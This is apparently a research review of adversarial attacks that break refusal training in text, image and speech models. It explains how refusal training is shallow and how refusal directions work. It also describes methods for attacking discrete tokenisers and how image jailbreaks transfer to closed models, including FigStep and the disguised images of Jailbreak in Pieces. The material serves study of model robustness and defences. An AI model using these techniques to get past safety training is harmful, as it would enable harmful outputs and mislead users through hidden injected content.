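The region of successful vectors is smaller for longer target texts. Tarasov and colleagues followed one search for a vector that would make an eight-billion-parameter Llama model reproduce a 1,000-token text, and mapped the vectors around the search's path. The area where the model reproduced nearly all of the target shrank as the target grew from 100 tokens to 1,000. The map is only a two-dimensional slice through a space of thousands of dimensions, but it fits the intuition that there are more ways to force a short reply than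 a long one.

A vector can store a text without being useful to an attacker who wants a working assistant. Tarasov and colleagues placed tuned vectors in front of multiple-choice questions, leaving the original wording in place. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent. On MMLU, a general knowledge test for which the model had to write out its answers, it gave no valid answers when they added a vector tuned to store the whole prompt. Adding a random vector did almost no harm. Forcing a model to produce a fixed text is evidently quite different from getting it to apply its abilities to a harmful request.

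### How little capacity a compliant opening needs

Kuratov and colleagues also measured storage in bits, so capacity can be compared with the number of bits needed to break a refusal. Forcing a text that a model would write with probability P takes −log₂P bits, which is the attack loss from the first section expressed in bits. In their experiments, one vector could store a text of any length as long as forcing it took fewer bits than a limit that depended on the model. The limit was roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, both for books and for random words, and about 400 bits for Pythia-160M on books.

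Forcing a compliant opening takes far less information. If refusal training has lowered the opening's probability to one in a thousand, forcing it requires 10 bits, and at one in a billion it requires 30. One free vector in Llama-3.1-8B could supply about 150 times those 30 bits, and an image supplies many vectors.

An image can't set those vectors freely, so its capacity is smaller. For a rough estimate for MiniGPT-4, suppose that an image could set all 24,576 numbers in the bottleneck independently and that each output bit took 20 input bits. The image would then control about 20,000 bits of output, or 1,300 random tokens. The first assumption is certainly too generous, and the second comes from much smaller models. But even if the estimate is hundreds of times too high, the image would still control enough tokens for a compliant opening.

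Text has enough capacity too. The 10^128 texts in Qi and colleagues' count correspond to 425 bits. Fort's token swaps needed about 8.3 bits of input to control each bit of output. At that rate, 425 bits would control around 50 bits of output, more than the 30 or so needed to force a one-in-a-billion opening. This agrees with the success of GCG and with Carlini and colleagues' brute-force proof that text solutions exist where weaker searches miss them. Image attacks have broken refusals more often, but the ease of the search explains this better than the difference between 10^362,507 possible images and 10^128 possible texts.

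By Fort's multiplier, a 20-token suffix should dictate only two or three random tokens, but Zou and colleagues' suffixes made Vicuna-7B write 88 of 100 harmful sentences exactly. Counting bits instead of tokens also explains this result. A natural sentence takes far fewer bits to dictate than a random string of the same length, because once it has begun, the model finds many of the later words likely anyway. Vicuna is also a hundred times larger than Pythia-70M, and GCG searches better than a single pass through the tokens.

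Capacity matters most when the attacker wants a long, exact and improbable reply, such as a command containing a random password. An attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing usually has far more capacity than they need.

### What refusal training leaves out

A model usually refuses requests similar to the harmful ones in its training examples. But those examples consist of ordinary sentences and, for some models, ordinary pictures, so training on them does not directly constrain how the model responds to vectors that a gradient search has pushed far from anything in the data.

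An input doesn't make a model fail just by being strange, as Peri and colleagues showed with random noise and Tarasov and colleagues showed with a random vector. Only a tiny share of strange inputs cause failure, and an attacker finds them by searching.

A model can resist attacks through images without being trained on images. Circuit Breakers, a defense trained only on text, stopped nearly all of Rando and colleagues' image attacks, presumably because it acts on internal processing that images and text partly share. How well refusal training protects a model seems to depend on what the training changes inside the model as well as on which inputs it included.

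### The first few tokens of a refusal

Refusal training may also change little of a reply beyond its first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the same models before refusal training. Using 330 harmful requests paired with prewritten harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each point in the answer. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

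To see why this matters, split the probability of a harmful reply h into its first token h₁ and the rest:

p(h | q) = p(h₁ | q) · p(rest | q, h₁).

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by pushing only the probability of its opening words towards zero, without changing how likely the rest is once those words are in place. The model then refuses in ordinary tests, but an attacker who makes the opening likely again needs little further effort to get the rest of the answer.

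Qi and colleagues supported this with two experiments on how replies begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 per cent of the requests. When the team forced the version without refusal training to begin with refusal phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. So even a model with no refusal training looks fairly safe if its replies are made to start with a refusal.

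The team also tested the reverse by writing the first tokens of a harmful answer into the chat model's reply and letting it continue. With five such tokens, the model gave harmful answers 42.1 per cent of the time, and 40 tokens raised this only to 57.0 per cent.

The likely cause is that models get almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening.

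Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example showed a plain refusal. The rest of the time, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 requests.

| Attack | Original model | After further training |
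|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

These results are the best evidence that training matters separately from capacity. The further training didn't change the width or precision of the vectors, or the size of the vocabulary. If those alone determined whether an attack could succeed, GCG should have worked as well as before. Fort allowed that training against attacks might change χ, but that would also mean that training matters.

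GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow refusal can't be the whole problem. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra plain refusals. The experiments covered only text, so their link to image attacks is indirect. Carlini and colleagues' image attack fits this account well because it targeted the opening of a reply. But in 2023 Qi and colleagues tuned an image to make the model produce 66 derogatory sentences with no request attached, and the image also made the model comply with requests on other subjects. Changing a few opening words doesn't obviously explain that.

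*ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to make use of the established finding that refusal training mostly affects the start of a reply. Its model writes an assessment, then a decision token that controls the rest of the response. The changes from training spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and then fade. Safety no longer depends on a short refusal phrase, though an attacker who knew about the design could presumably target the decision token instead.

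A model can also represent harm deep into a reply without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at later points in a reply and examines the model's internal vectors there. A simple classifier can separate harmful from harmless content more clearly the further the reply has gone. It separates them much less clearly when applied to the last ordinary token of the reply. So "shallow" describes where refusal training changes the model's behaviour, and the model may still have the information it would need to stop later.

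### Refusal inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the internal features that come before a refusal. The usual method uses hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer inside the model. It averages them over harmful prompts, does the same for harmless prompts, and subtracts:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

The result r is called a refusal direction. According to *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from the hidden states disables refusal and adding it causes refusal. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) applies a version of this test to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. It replaces each hidden state h with h − α·r to suppress refusal or h + α·r to strengthen it, where α sets the size of the change. The weights, image and prompt stay the same, so any change in behaviour must come from the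 altered hidden states.

If a single direction, r, controls refusal, an attack should need very little capacity to suppress it. The attacker would only have to push the hidden states below some threshold along r, whatever happens in the thousands of other directions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) builds a defence on the same idea. The defence strengthens refusal when a hidden state already points along r and strengthens acceptance when it doesn't.

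The single direction is probably a simplification. *Compositional Unalignment* lists later studies that found several independent safety directions, and others that found models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. It also reports that some directions that classifiers could read clearly had no effect on behaviour when researchers changed them, so a feature that accompanies refusal doesn't always cause it.

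Images can weaken the refusal signal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) calculated a refusal direction for Qwen3-VL-32B and measured how closely the hidden states matched it just before the reply. With a picture of a harmful object, the match was strong in the later layers, where refusal normally peaks. Replacing the object in the picture with something else almost eliminated the match, although the request still concerned the harmful object. *Compositional Unalignment* cites a finding that the refusal vector shrinks sharply in the middle layers when the image and the text conflict.

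This fits the training-coverage explanation. The model had learned to refuse when it recognised harmful content, and the altered prompt no longer looked like the examples it had learned from. But the researchers changed the picture's visible content rather than tuning its pixels with gradients. A picture of coloured static might suppress the same signal, or it might leave the signal intact and force a compliant opening in some other way. Measuring the refusal direction at each step of an ordinary image attack would help show which happens. The closest work that *Compositional Unalignment* mentions is by Song and colleagues, who optimised a vision-language model's input to move it across an internal boundary linked to refusal.

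## Does converting images or sound into discrete tokens close the route?

A digital picture is already discrete, since each colour value has only 256 possible settings. Gradient searches can still find image attacks because the steps between settings are tiny compared with the changes an attacker makes. Converting the picture into tokens makes the steps much larger, but attackers have found several ways around that too.

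### Why 256 levels barely matter

If a search moves one colour value from 100 to 103.4, the saved file stores 103, which keeps 3 of the 3.4 levels of change. Another value may be rounded up and gain a little. The typical rounding error is about 0.29 of a level, less than 2 per cent of the full 16-level change allowed by a 16/255 budget.

An attacker can also avoid rounding by making each PGD step exactly one level. Each step moves every value by the same amount, so a picture that starts on whole levels stays on them. But if an attack changes every value by less than half a level, rounding restores the original picture. Carlini and colleagues' attack on LLaVA needed an average change equivalent to about half a level, so some of those pictures might stop working once saved, unless the attacker allowed for rounding during the search.

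Resizing is not a major obstacle either, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, and gradients pass through an average. Averaging four pixels gives 1,021 possible values instead of 256, until the software rounds the result.

Lossy compression such as JPEG is harsher because it discards fine detail, which can include much of a faint perturbation. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) tested lossy compression on sound by converting tuned recordings to MP3 and AAC. Attacks that sought harmful help became weaker, but for more than 20 per cent of requests they still worked at least once in ten tries. Attacks that only had to force a fixed phrase still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither kind of attack had been optimised to survive compression.

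The 256 levels are also in order, and the effect of level 101 on the model lies between those of levels 100 and 102. Token numbers are only labels. Entry 5,001 in a vocabulary may be unrelated to entry 5,000, so a search over text can't move in small steps.

### Vector quantisation

Some models convert pictures into tokens by vector quantisation. An encoder first turns the picture into a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂, …, h_T. A codebook, learned in training and then fixed, holds K other vectors e₁, …, e_K. The quantiser finds the codebook entry nearest to each h:

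q_i = the k that minimises ‖h_i − e_k‖.

In a model such as Meta's Chameleon, the language model receives only the entry's number, q_i, and looks it up in an embedding table as it would a word.

If a codebook has just two entries, at 0 and 10 on a line, encoder outputs of 4.0 and 4.9 both become entry 0 and give the same attack loss. At 5.1 the quantiser switches to entry 10 and the loss jumps. Between jumps the slope is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by that zero at the quantiser, so the gradient for the encoder and the pixels is also zero. The pixels still affect the answer, but an attacker can't use this gradient to work out how.

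Rounding a pixel has the same staircase shape and zero slope, but an attacker can ignore the rounding because the steps are so small that a straight line through them is nearly exact. The straight-through estimator treats a codebook in the same way. It uses the real quantiser in the forward pass, then computes gradients in the backward pass as if the quantiser had left each vector unchanged. The resulting gradient is inaccurate but can still point in a useful direction.

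Developers rely on straight-through updates to train a tokeniser's encoder and codebook together, as Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. The same method is therefore available to anyone who wants to attack the tokeniser.

### Chameleon and its stand-in

Chameleon's encoder produces 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each, while its language model uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a gradient for one can't simply be copied to the other. Rando and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to replace the quantiser and the table lookup. They used public images because Meta had not released Chameleon's training data.

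They built two versions. The embedding version turns each encoder vector directly into an embedding close to that of the correct token. The one-hot version predicts which token the quantiser would choose and gives the language model a blend of token embeddings weighted by those predictions, much like the relaxation methods for text.

An attacker who runs the stand-in is attacking a modified model. A picture submitted to Chameleon as Meta built it goes through the real quantiser, which cut the success rate from about 70 per cent to 47.5 per cent for the one-hot version and to zero for the embedding version.

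A test of temperature helps to explain the loss. Temperature controls how widely the one-hot version spreads its weight across tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Temperature | With the real quantiser | With the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 46.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 25.6 |

At low temperatures the network puts nearly all its weight on one token, and the gradient for the others almost vanishes. Higher temperatures restore the gradient, but the search can then rely on blends of tokens that the real quantiser never produces, so an intermediate temperature works best. This pattern is clearer than the individual figures, because several of the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of the 80 requests in the main test.

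The choice of target mattered as much. When the search aimed only for the word "Sure", success fell to 14–19 per cent, even with the stand-in. The search needed a longer target opening that mentioned the subject of the request.

The study's headline figure is 72.5 per cent, for a single picture tested on requests it was not tuned on. The embedding version produced that picture, and the published results don't specify whether the stand-in was still in place during that test. It probably was, since that version failed completely on single requests with the real quantiser. The 47.5 per cent figure is therefore the safer measure of what an ordinary image file can do to Chameleon.

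The Circuit Breakers defence stopped nearly all the pictures tuned for single requests, but it was slightly less effective against a picture tuned on 20 requests, which succeeded 10 per cent of the time. A filter for improbable text would do little to stop the tuned pictures, because their token sequences were more predictable (lower in perplexity) under Chameleon than those of ordinary pictures. GCG's suffixes, by contrast, raised the input's perplexity by an average of 2.51 points per token.

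### Newer image tokenisers

Later work suggests that using a codebook does not guarantee the partial resistance seen in Chameleon. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok, a 2025 tokeniser that can also classify pictures by matching them with text. Its average accuracy on three sets of photographs fell from 84.1 per cent to zero when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 2/255.

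They also attacked a chat model that combines UniTok with Llama-2-7B. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures fell from 66.9 per cent to 10.0 per cent at 2/255 and 6.4 per cent at 4/255. These attacks only had to cause wrong answers, which is easier than making a model comply with a harmful request, but they show that a codebook can fail to remove even changes too small to see.

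Their simplest attack pushes the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions and relies on many of them landing nearer to other codebook entries. The attacker needs the encoder but not the quantiser's codebook or the language model. On classifiers, this attack often did nearly as much damage as one on the whole system, though it was weaker at the smallest budgets.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Q-MLLM*, which uses vector quantisation as a defence. Their model compares 576 patch vectors with one codebook and a single vector for the whole image with another. It resisted 98.4 per cent of jailbreak attacks on average, which they attribute to the quantiser blocking the attacker's gradient.

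We can't tell from that average how much the blocked gradient contributed, because the average includes attacks that generate new pictures instead of tuning pixels and so need no gradient. The model also refuses to process any picture whose summary vector matches a codebook entry associated with harmful images. A failed gradient attack is informative only if the search had a way past the quantiser, because a search that receives a gradient of zero will fail whether or not a successful picture exists. Weak text attacks once made Vicuna look safe in a similar way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018, working on image classifiers, that rough approximations can restore the gradient through this kind of barrier, and Rando and colleagues built on that work.

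Training the encoder to resist attacks helped UniTok more reliably. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained the encoder to give altered pictures nearly the same vectors as the originals. With an encoder trained on changes of up to 8/255, the chat model kept 47.1 per cent accuracy at 2/255 and 39.4 per cent at 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 66.9 to 59.1 per cent. The codebook and language model were the same as before, so the improvement came from the encoder.

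### Continuous and discrete speech

Speech models also differ in whether they use continuous features or discrete tokens. *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue systems, found no consensus on which design is better. Some systems adapt continuous features from a speech encoder such as Whisper or HuBERT to the language model. Others use a codec, a program that compresses sound into a short code, and add the codes to the language model's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues found continuous models more common, partly because discrete tokens lose information.

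According to *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), whether a model converts sound into discrete tokens determines whether an attacker works on the waveform or on the tokens. In practice, an attacker who can only play or upload a recording has to work on both, because the tokens determine what the language model does and the attacker has to find a sound that produces them.

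*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) splits the attack into two searches, using SpeechGPT as an example. SpeechGPT assigns each short frame of sound to the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. The first search looks for a sequence of audio tokens that lowers the attack loss. The second tunes the waveform until the encoder's vector for each frame is closer to the centre of the chosen token than to any other centre. This second search has a usable gradient because it measures distances before the nearest centre replaces the vector.

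A weakness of the split is that the best token sequence may be one that no acceptable recording can produce. Kang and colleagues report a success rate 40 per cent higher on average than that of text attacks read aloud by software. But Chen and colleagues classify two of the three models in that average as taking continuous input, so the average is weak evidence about the discrete case.

*Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) also targets SpeechGPT but replaces the gradient with a greedy search. The attack converts a spoken request into tokens, adds a short random sequence, improves that sequence by trying alternatives, and turns the result back into sound. The search is therefore over tokens, as in an attack on text.

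Chen and colleagues' gradient method works only on continuous models, so they attacked two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, with recordings tuned on other models. At least one of ten tries succeeded for 9 to 21 per cent of requests to SpeechGPT and 15 to 37 per cent of those to ICHIGO. These rates are well below those of direct attacks on continuous models, but the same recordings also did poorly on several continuous models, so the lower rates don't establish that tokens protected the discrete models.

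Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They used a single tokeniser, StableToken, which its developers designed to withstand noise. They trained a small language model on clean recordings to identify the intent of spoken commands from StableToken's vectors, taken either before or after quantisation, and tested it on clean, noisy and attacked recordings.

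| Input to the language model | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors before quantisation | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| Vectors after quantisation | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |

Quantisation lowered the score on clean speech and did not protect against the attack, which reduced the score by 62 points without quantisation and 63 points with it. StableToken resisted random noise but not noise that an attacker had tuned.

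The attack didn't use StableToken's gradients. Zhang and colleagues tuned the recordings to disrupt several other speech encoders, always before any quantisation, and the same recordings also disrupted StableToken. However, the attack only had to garble the meaning, and the added sound was much louder than in *SpeechGuard*, with roughly a fiftieth of the speech's energy on the main test recordings. No equally direct comparison appears to exist for jailbreaks through speech.

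### Search cost, number of inputs and control

Discretisation adds surprisingly little computation to a search when the attacker has the weights. A straight-through step still takes one forward and one backward pass. A stand-in needs some training and, as Rando and colleagues' results show, careful tuning. Attacking the encoder alone can take much less computation than attacking the whole model, because in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' setting the language model has ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokeniser. The computation needed rises sharply only if the attacker has to search over tokens directly.

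The number of distinct inputs falls much further. Before quantisation, Chameleon's encoder produces 262,144 numbers for a picture, which is about 4.2 million bits at 16 bits per number. In Rando and colleagues' one-hot version, each of the 1,024 positions holds one of 16,384 vocabulary entries. That is at most 14 bits per position, or 14,336 bits in all, about 290 times fewer. This still allows up to 10^4,316 token sequences, though real pictures may produce only some of them. By the previous section's count, forcing a compliant opening takes a few dozen bits, so the reduction is far more likely to limit attacks that dictate long replies than attacks that only need to get past a refusal.

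Converting inputs into discrete tokens reduces an attacker's precision most, because the attacker can easily change tokens but has difficulty choosing the new ones. In tests on another image tokeniser, TiTok, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that even failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. The model still gave the right answer in those cases, so many different token sequences must have much the same effect on it. Similarly, in speech, Zhang and colleagues' attack changed almost every token, and random noise of equal energy changed more than half.

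An attacker can dictate a model's reply without precise control over the tokens. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' published examples, pictures altered by at most 4/255 made the chat model built on UniTok write captions the attacker had chosen, including an instruction to transfer money to a numbered account. They give no success rate for these attacks, so the examples show only that such control is possible. When the encoder had been trained to resist attacks, the model still described what was in the pictures.

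## Do these attacks work on models whose weights the attacker cannot see?

These attacks sometimes work on models whose weights the attacker cannot see, but much less reliably than on models whose gradients the attacker can compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models private, so outsiders can't run PGD on them. The gradient-free search that worked on MiniGPT-4 doesn't solve this by itself, because it needs the loss, which an attacker can't calculate from a model's replies alone.

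An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can develop an attack on an open model, known as a surrogate, and try it on the closed one. If adversarial images transfer well, anyone can use a free model to prepare an attack on a closed system. Otherwise, white-box results mostly apply to systems that run on public weights. In 2023, text suffixes found with GCG transferred to several closed chatbots, so researchers had reason to expect the same of images.

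### Early signs of transfer

Qi and colleagues tuned pictures on each of their three models and tested them on the other two, using the text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated toxic.

| Picture tuned on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
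| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every transferred picture raised the rate. Pictures made on the other two models roughly doubled LLaVA's rate, while a direct attack raised it more than fivefold. Transfer worked best from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, where it produced 86 per cent of the increase from a direct attack. Those two have similar language models and image encoders, which differ from LLaVA's.

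The figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because for each pair Qi and colleagues reported only the most successful of four images with different perturbation budgets. The test was also easier than a jailbreak, since a model that continues an offensive text more offensively may still refuse to help with a crime.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. Most of these 40 belonged to Prismatic, a family of models with different encoders, language models and training data, so the team could check which of these affected transfer. Claude 3 Opus scored each reply on whether it was both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful aim.

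The team tuned images on 30 models, one model at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was tuned on after fewer than 500 steps of tuning, and also worked on requests not used in tuning, but it had little or no effect on any other model. Transfer was no better when two models shared an encoder or a language model, and safety training of the language model made no difference.

Tuning one image on several models at once often improves transfer in other settings, so one study tried it on three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

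Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. Four Prismatic models shared the same encoder, language model and starting weights in the connecting layers, and the only difference was that three had extra training data. An image tuned on one of them raised the average score on the other three from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was tuned on.

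Further training of the model weakened the attack. An image tuned on the model after one pass through its training data scored 87.5 per cent. After the model had made two more passes, the same image scored about 40 per cent, not far above the 30 per cent baseline with no attack.

One difference in training prevented transfer. Developers can train the connecting layers and the language model together from the start, or train the connecting layers alone first. Images tuned on models trained together from the start never worked on the model whose connecting layers were trained first, even when the team tuned an image on eight of that model's close relatives. For the other models in this group, tuning on eight close relatives was enough to bring the score near its maximum.

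Niu and colleagues earlier reported that image jailbreaks transferred to several open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this result, partly because Niu's team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success and didn't report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer's team sent LLaVA the request from one published example without the image, it gave almost the same harmful answer. They stress that their own failure to find transferable images doesn't prove that none exist.

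### Too much freedom, or a private code?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the search too many degrees of freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible images of the size they used, compared with roughly 10^100 possible 20-token suffixes. If a huge number of images break the surrogate, the search may well find one that exploits quirks no other model has.

Adding more surrogates might not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose only one image in 10^1,000 breaks any given model, and the models' weaknesses are unrelated. Then one image in 10^8,000 breaks all eight models in a group, and there are still more than 10^1,800,000 such images. Almost all of them fail on a ninth model.

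The argument holds only if the weaknesses are unrelated, and a large number of possible images doesn't guarantee that. Attackers can also choose from many possible images when they target image classifiers, yet adversarial images often transfer between classifiers.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this difference. It separates attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, the vectors it computes from that input. Attacks on the input can transfer between models that respond alike to the same inputs. Those models may still use quite different vectors internally, so an attack on one model's representation may not work on another.

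They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input x into H features, φ(x), and compute a score

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network uses the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same score for every input, and any change to x changes both scores equally. But adding the same vector δ directly to both networks' features changes the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ).

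If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first network, δ changes the second network on average only about √(2/(πH)) times as much as the first, where H is the number of features. For H = 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's embeddings, that is 1.2 per cent. Half the time, the change in the second network is in the wrong direction.

Experiments on image classifiers fit the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to the pixels transferred between classifiers with little loss, while changes to the hidden layers mostly failed to transfer. Each image had only 3,072 values, but that still allows about 10^7,400 possible images, so an attack can have far more freedom than a text suffix and still transfer.

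Language models behaved in much the same way. Soft prompts of 80 vectors, tuned on one model, rarely worked on others with the same embedding width. Text suffixes transferred better. Gupta and colleagues tuned suffixes with GCG on pairs of Prismatic models and tested them on 14 others from the same family, without any images. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model. Suffixes tended to work better on models that shared a language model with those they were tuned on.

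Gupta and colleagues try to explain why image attacks fail to transfer between models when text suffixes can. They treat an image as an attack on the representation because the language model receives it as vectors rather than tokens. This classification is debatable, because the attacker changes a picture file, which is as much an input as a sentence is, and two models that computed the same function of that file would both be vulnerable. The proof assumes that the two models agree on every input, but vision-language models may agree on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an image that optimization has moved far from anything in their training data.

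The theory fits the pattern of failures. The connecting layers determine which vectors the language model receives, and training those layers differently was enough to stop transfer. Gupta and colleagues also report that image attacks can transfer when two models' vectors are closely aligned after the projector.

### Making the image less specific

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made attacks transfer much better by restricting the search. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image during tuning, so only patterns that survive these changes are useful. A penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels removes some of the remaining fine detail. The resulting images contain letter-like shapes, which Cui and colleagues think work on many models because so many learn to read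 text in pictures.

UltraBreak also changes the attack loss. The usual loss rewards only one exact wording, so a different reply that would serve the attacker equally well can count as a failure. UltraBreak instead averages the embeddings of possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them, and compares the direction of that average with the embeddings of the words still to come in the desired reply. Similar wordings therefore also reduce the loss somewhat.

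Cui and colleagues blame the poor transfer of earlier attacks on a spiky loss landscape, in which a slight change to the image can make the loss jump. They plotted the loss around partly tuned images and found that it varied much more smoothly with their version of the attack. Each plot shows only two random directions out of a huge number, so a test in which they removed parts of the attack is more informative. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL-7B, and the last column gives the average success rate on four other open models. The requests came from AdvBench, and the figures are percentages.

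| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 6 |
| Reworded request, no tuned image | 10 | 26 |
| New loss, unrestricted image | 63 | 30 |
| Usual loss, restricted image | 58 | 40 |
| Full attack | 73 | 58 |

With the new loss but no restrictions, the image worked well on the surrogate but added only about four points on the other models, so a smoother loss alone isn't enough to make an image transfer. Restricting the image mattered more, and the new loss seems to help mainly by making the restricted search easier. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that attackers would need tighter constraints.

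The second row is an important control because UltraBreak also rewords each request to ask for a list of steps and dictate how the answer should begin. On LLaVA-1.6, the rewording alone succeeded 91 per cent of the time, and adding the image raised this to only 93 per cent. The image clearly contributed on the other three models, where success averaged 4 per cent with the rewording alone and 46 per cent with the full attack.

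The main results cover five open models besides the surrogate: Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V-Thinking. UltraBreak raised their average compliance from 6.0 to 52.2 per cent on AdvBench, from 40.6 to 71.0 per cent on SafeBench, and from 35.1 to 58.5 per cent on MM-SafetyBench. All these requests used the same image, tuned on one surrogate.

UMK, an older attack that tunes an image and a text suffix together, is an example of overfitting. It succeeded on 97.8 per cent of SafeBench requests on the surrogate but only 20.0 per cent on the other models, where requests with no attack succeeded about twice as often.

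UltraBreak's results on closed models were weaker, as the table shows.

| Model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Average | 20.0 | 32.3 |

The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests per model, so each increase may be only five to seven extra answers. All three models answered more requests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But Cui and colleagues had left out the most harmful requests, and some of the increase may come from the rewording. These are also small, older models, so the results may not apply to the companies' most capable ones. Among open models, UltraBreak generally transferred less well to larger target models and better from larger surrogates.

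An attacker may not need gradients. FigStep puts part of a harmful request into a picture as readable text and asks the model to complete it. Its average success rate was 66.5 per cent on the same five open models and SafeBench requests, not far below UltraBreak's 71.0 per cent, and it did better than UltraBreak on Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V-Thinking. However, the attacker needs a new picture for every request.

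### Attacks through a shared encoder

Some attackers tune an image using only the encoder, so they don't need the language model's weights. They can do this because developers often build new models around an existing public encoder. The attacker still needs the encoder's weights, so the attack is black-box only for the rest of the system.

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) used this method to disguise harmful pictures. The program changes the pixels of a harmless-looking image until the CLIP encoder gives it almost the same features as a harmful picture. This took 10 to 15 minutes per image on a modest graphics processor. The attacker then sends the disguised image with a vague question that doesn't name the harmful subject, and the model takes the subject from the image.

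Three volunteers judged the replies without seeing the inputs. The most successful images copied the features of pictures that combined harmful objects with written words. They succeeded 87 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 63 per cent on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Images that copied CLIP's features for a harmful sentence succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to the gap between image and text features.

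A likely reason this worked, when a shared encoder hadn't helped in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, is that Shayegani and colleagues copied the features of real pictures. Any model built on CLIP has learned to interpret such features, whatever its connecting layers look like. Nothing kept Schaeffer and colleagues' search near real pictures, so it could settle on features that only one model's connecting layers turned into a successful attack.

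The gradient search in *Jailbreak in Pieces* mainly hides the harmful picture. The model fails to refuse because neither the vague question nor the harmless-looking image contains the whole request. A model that had learned to refuse the undisguised picture should also refuse the disguised one, because the two produce nearly the same features.

Shayegani and colleagues also tested the attack as a malicious third party would use it. Users asked for harmless help, such as a job cover letter, while the image contained hidden content that the attacker wanted in the reply. LLaVA included this content 75 to 81 per cent of the time on average, depending on the type of picture copied, and LLaMA-Adapter V2 did so 36 to 42 per cent of the time.

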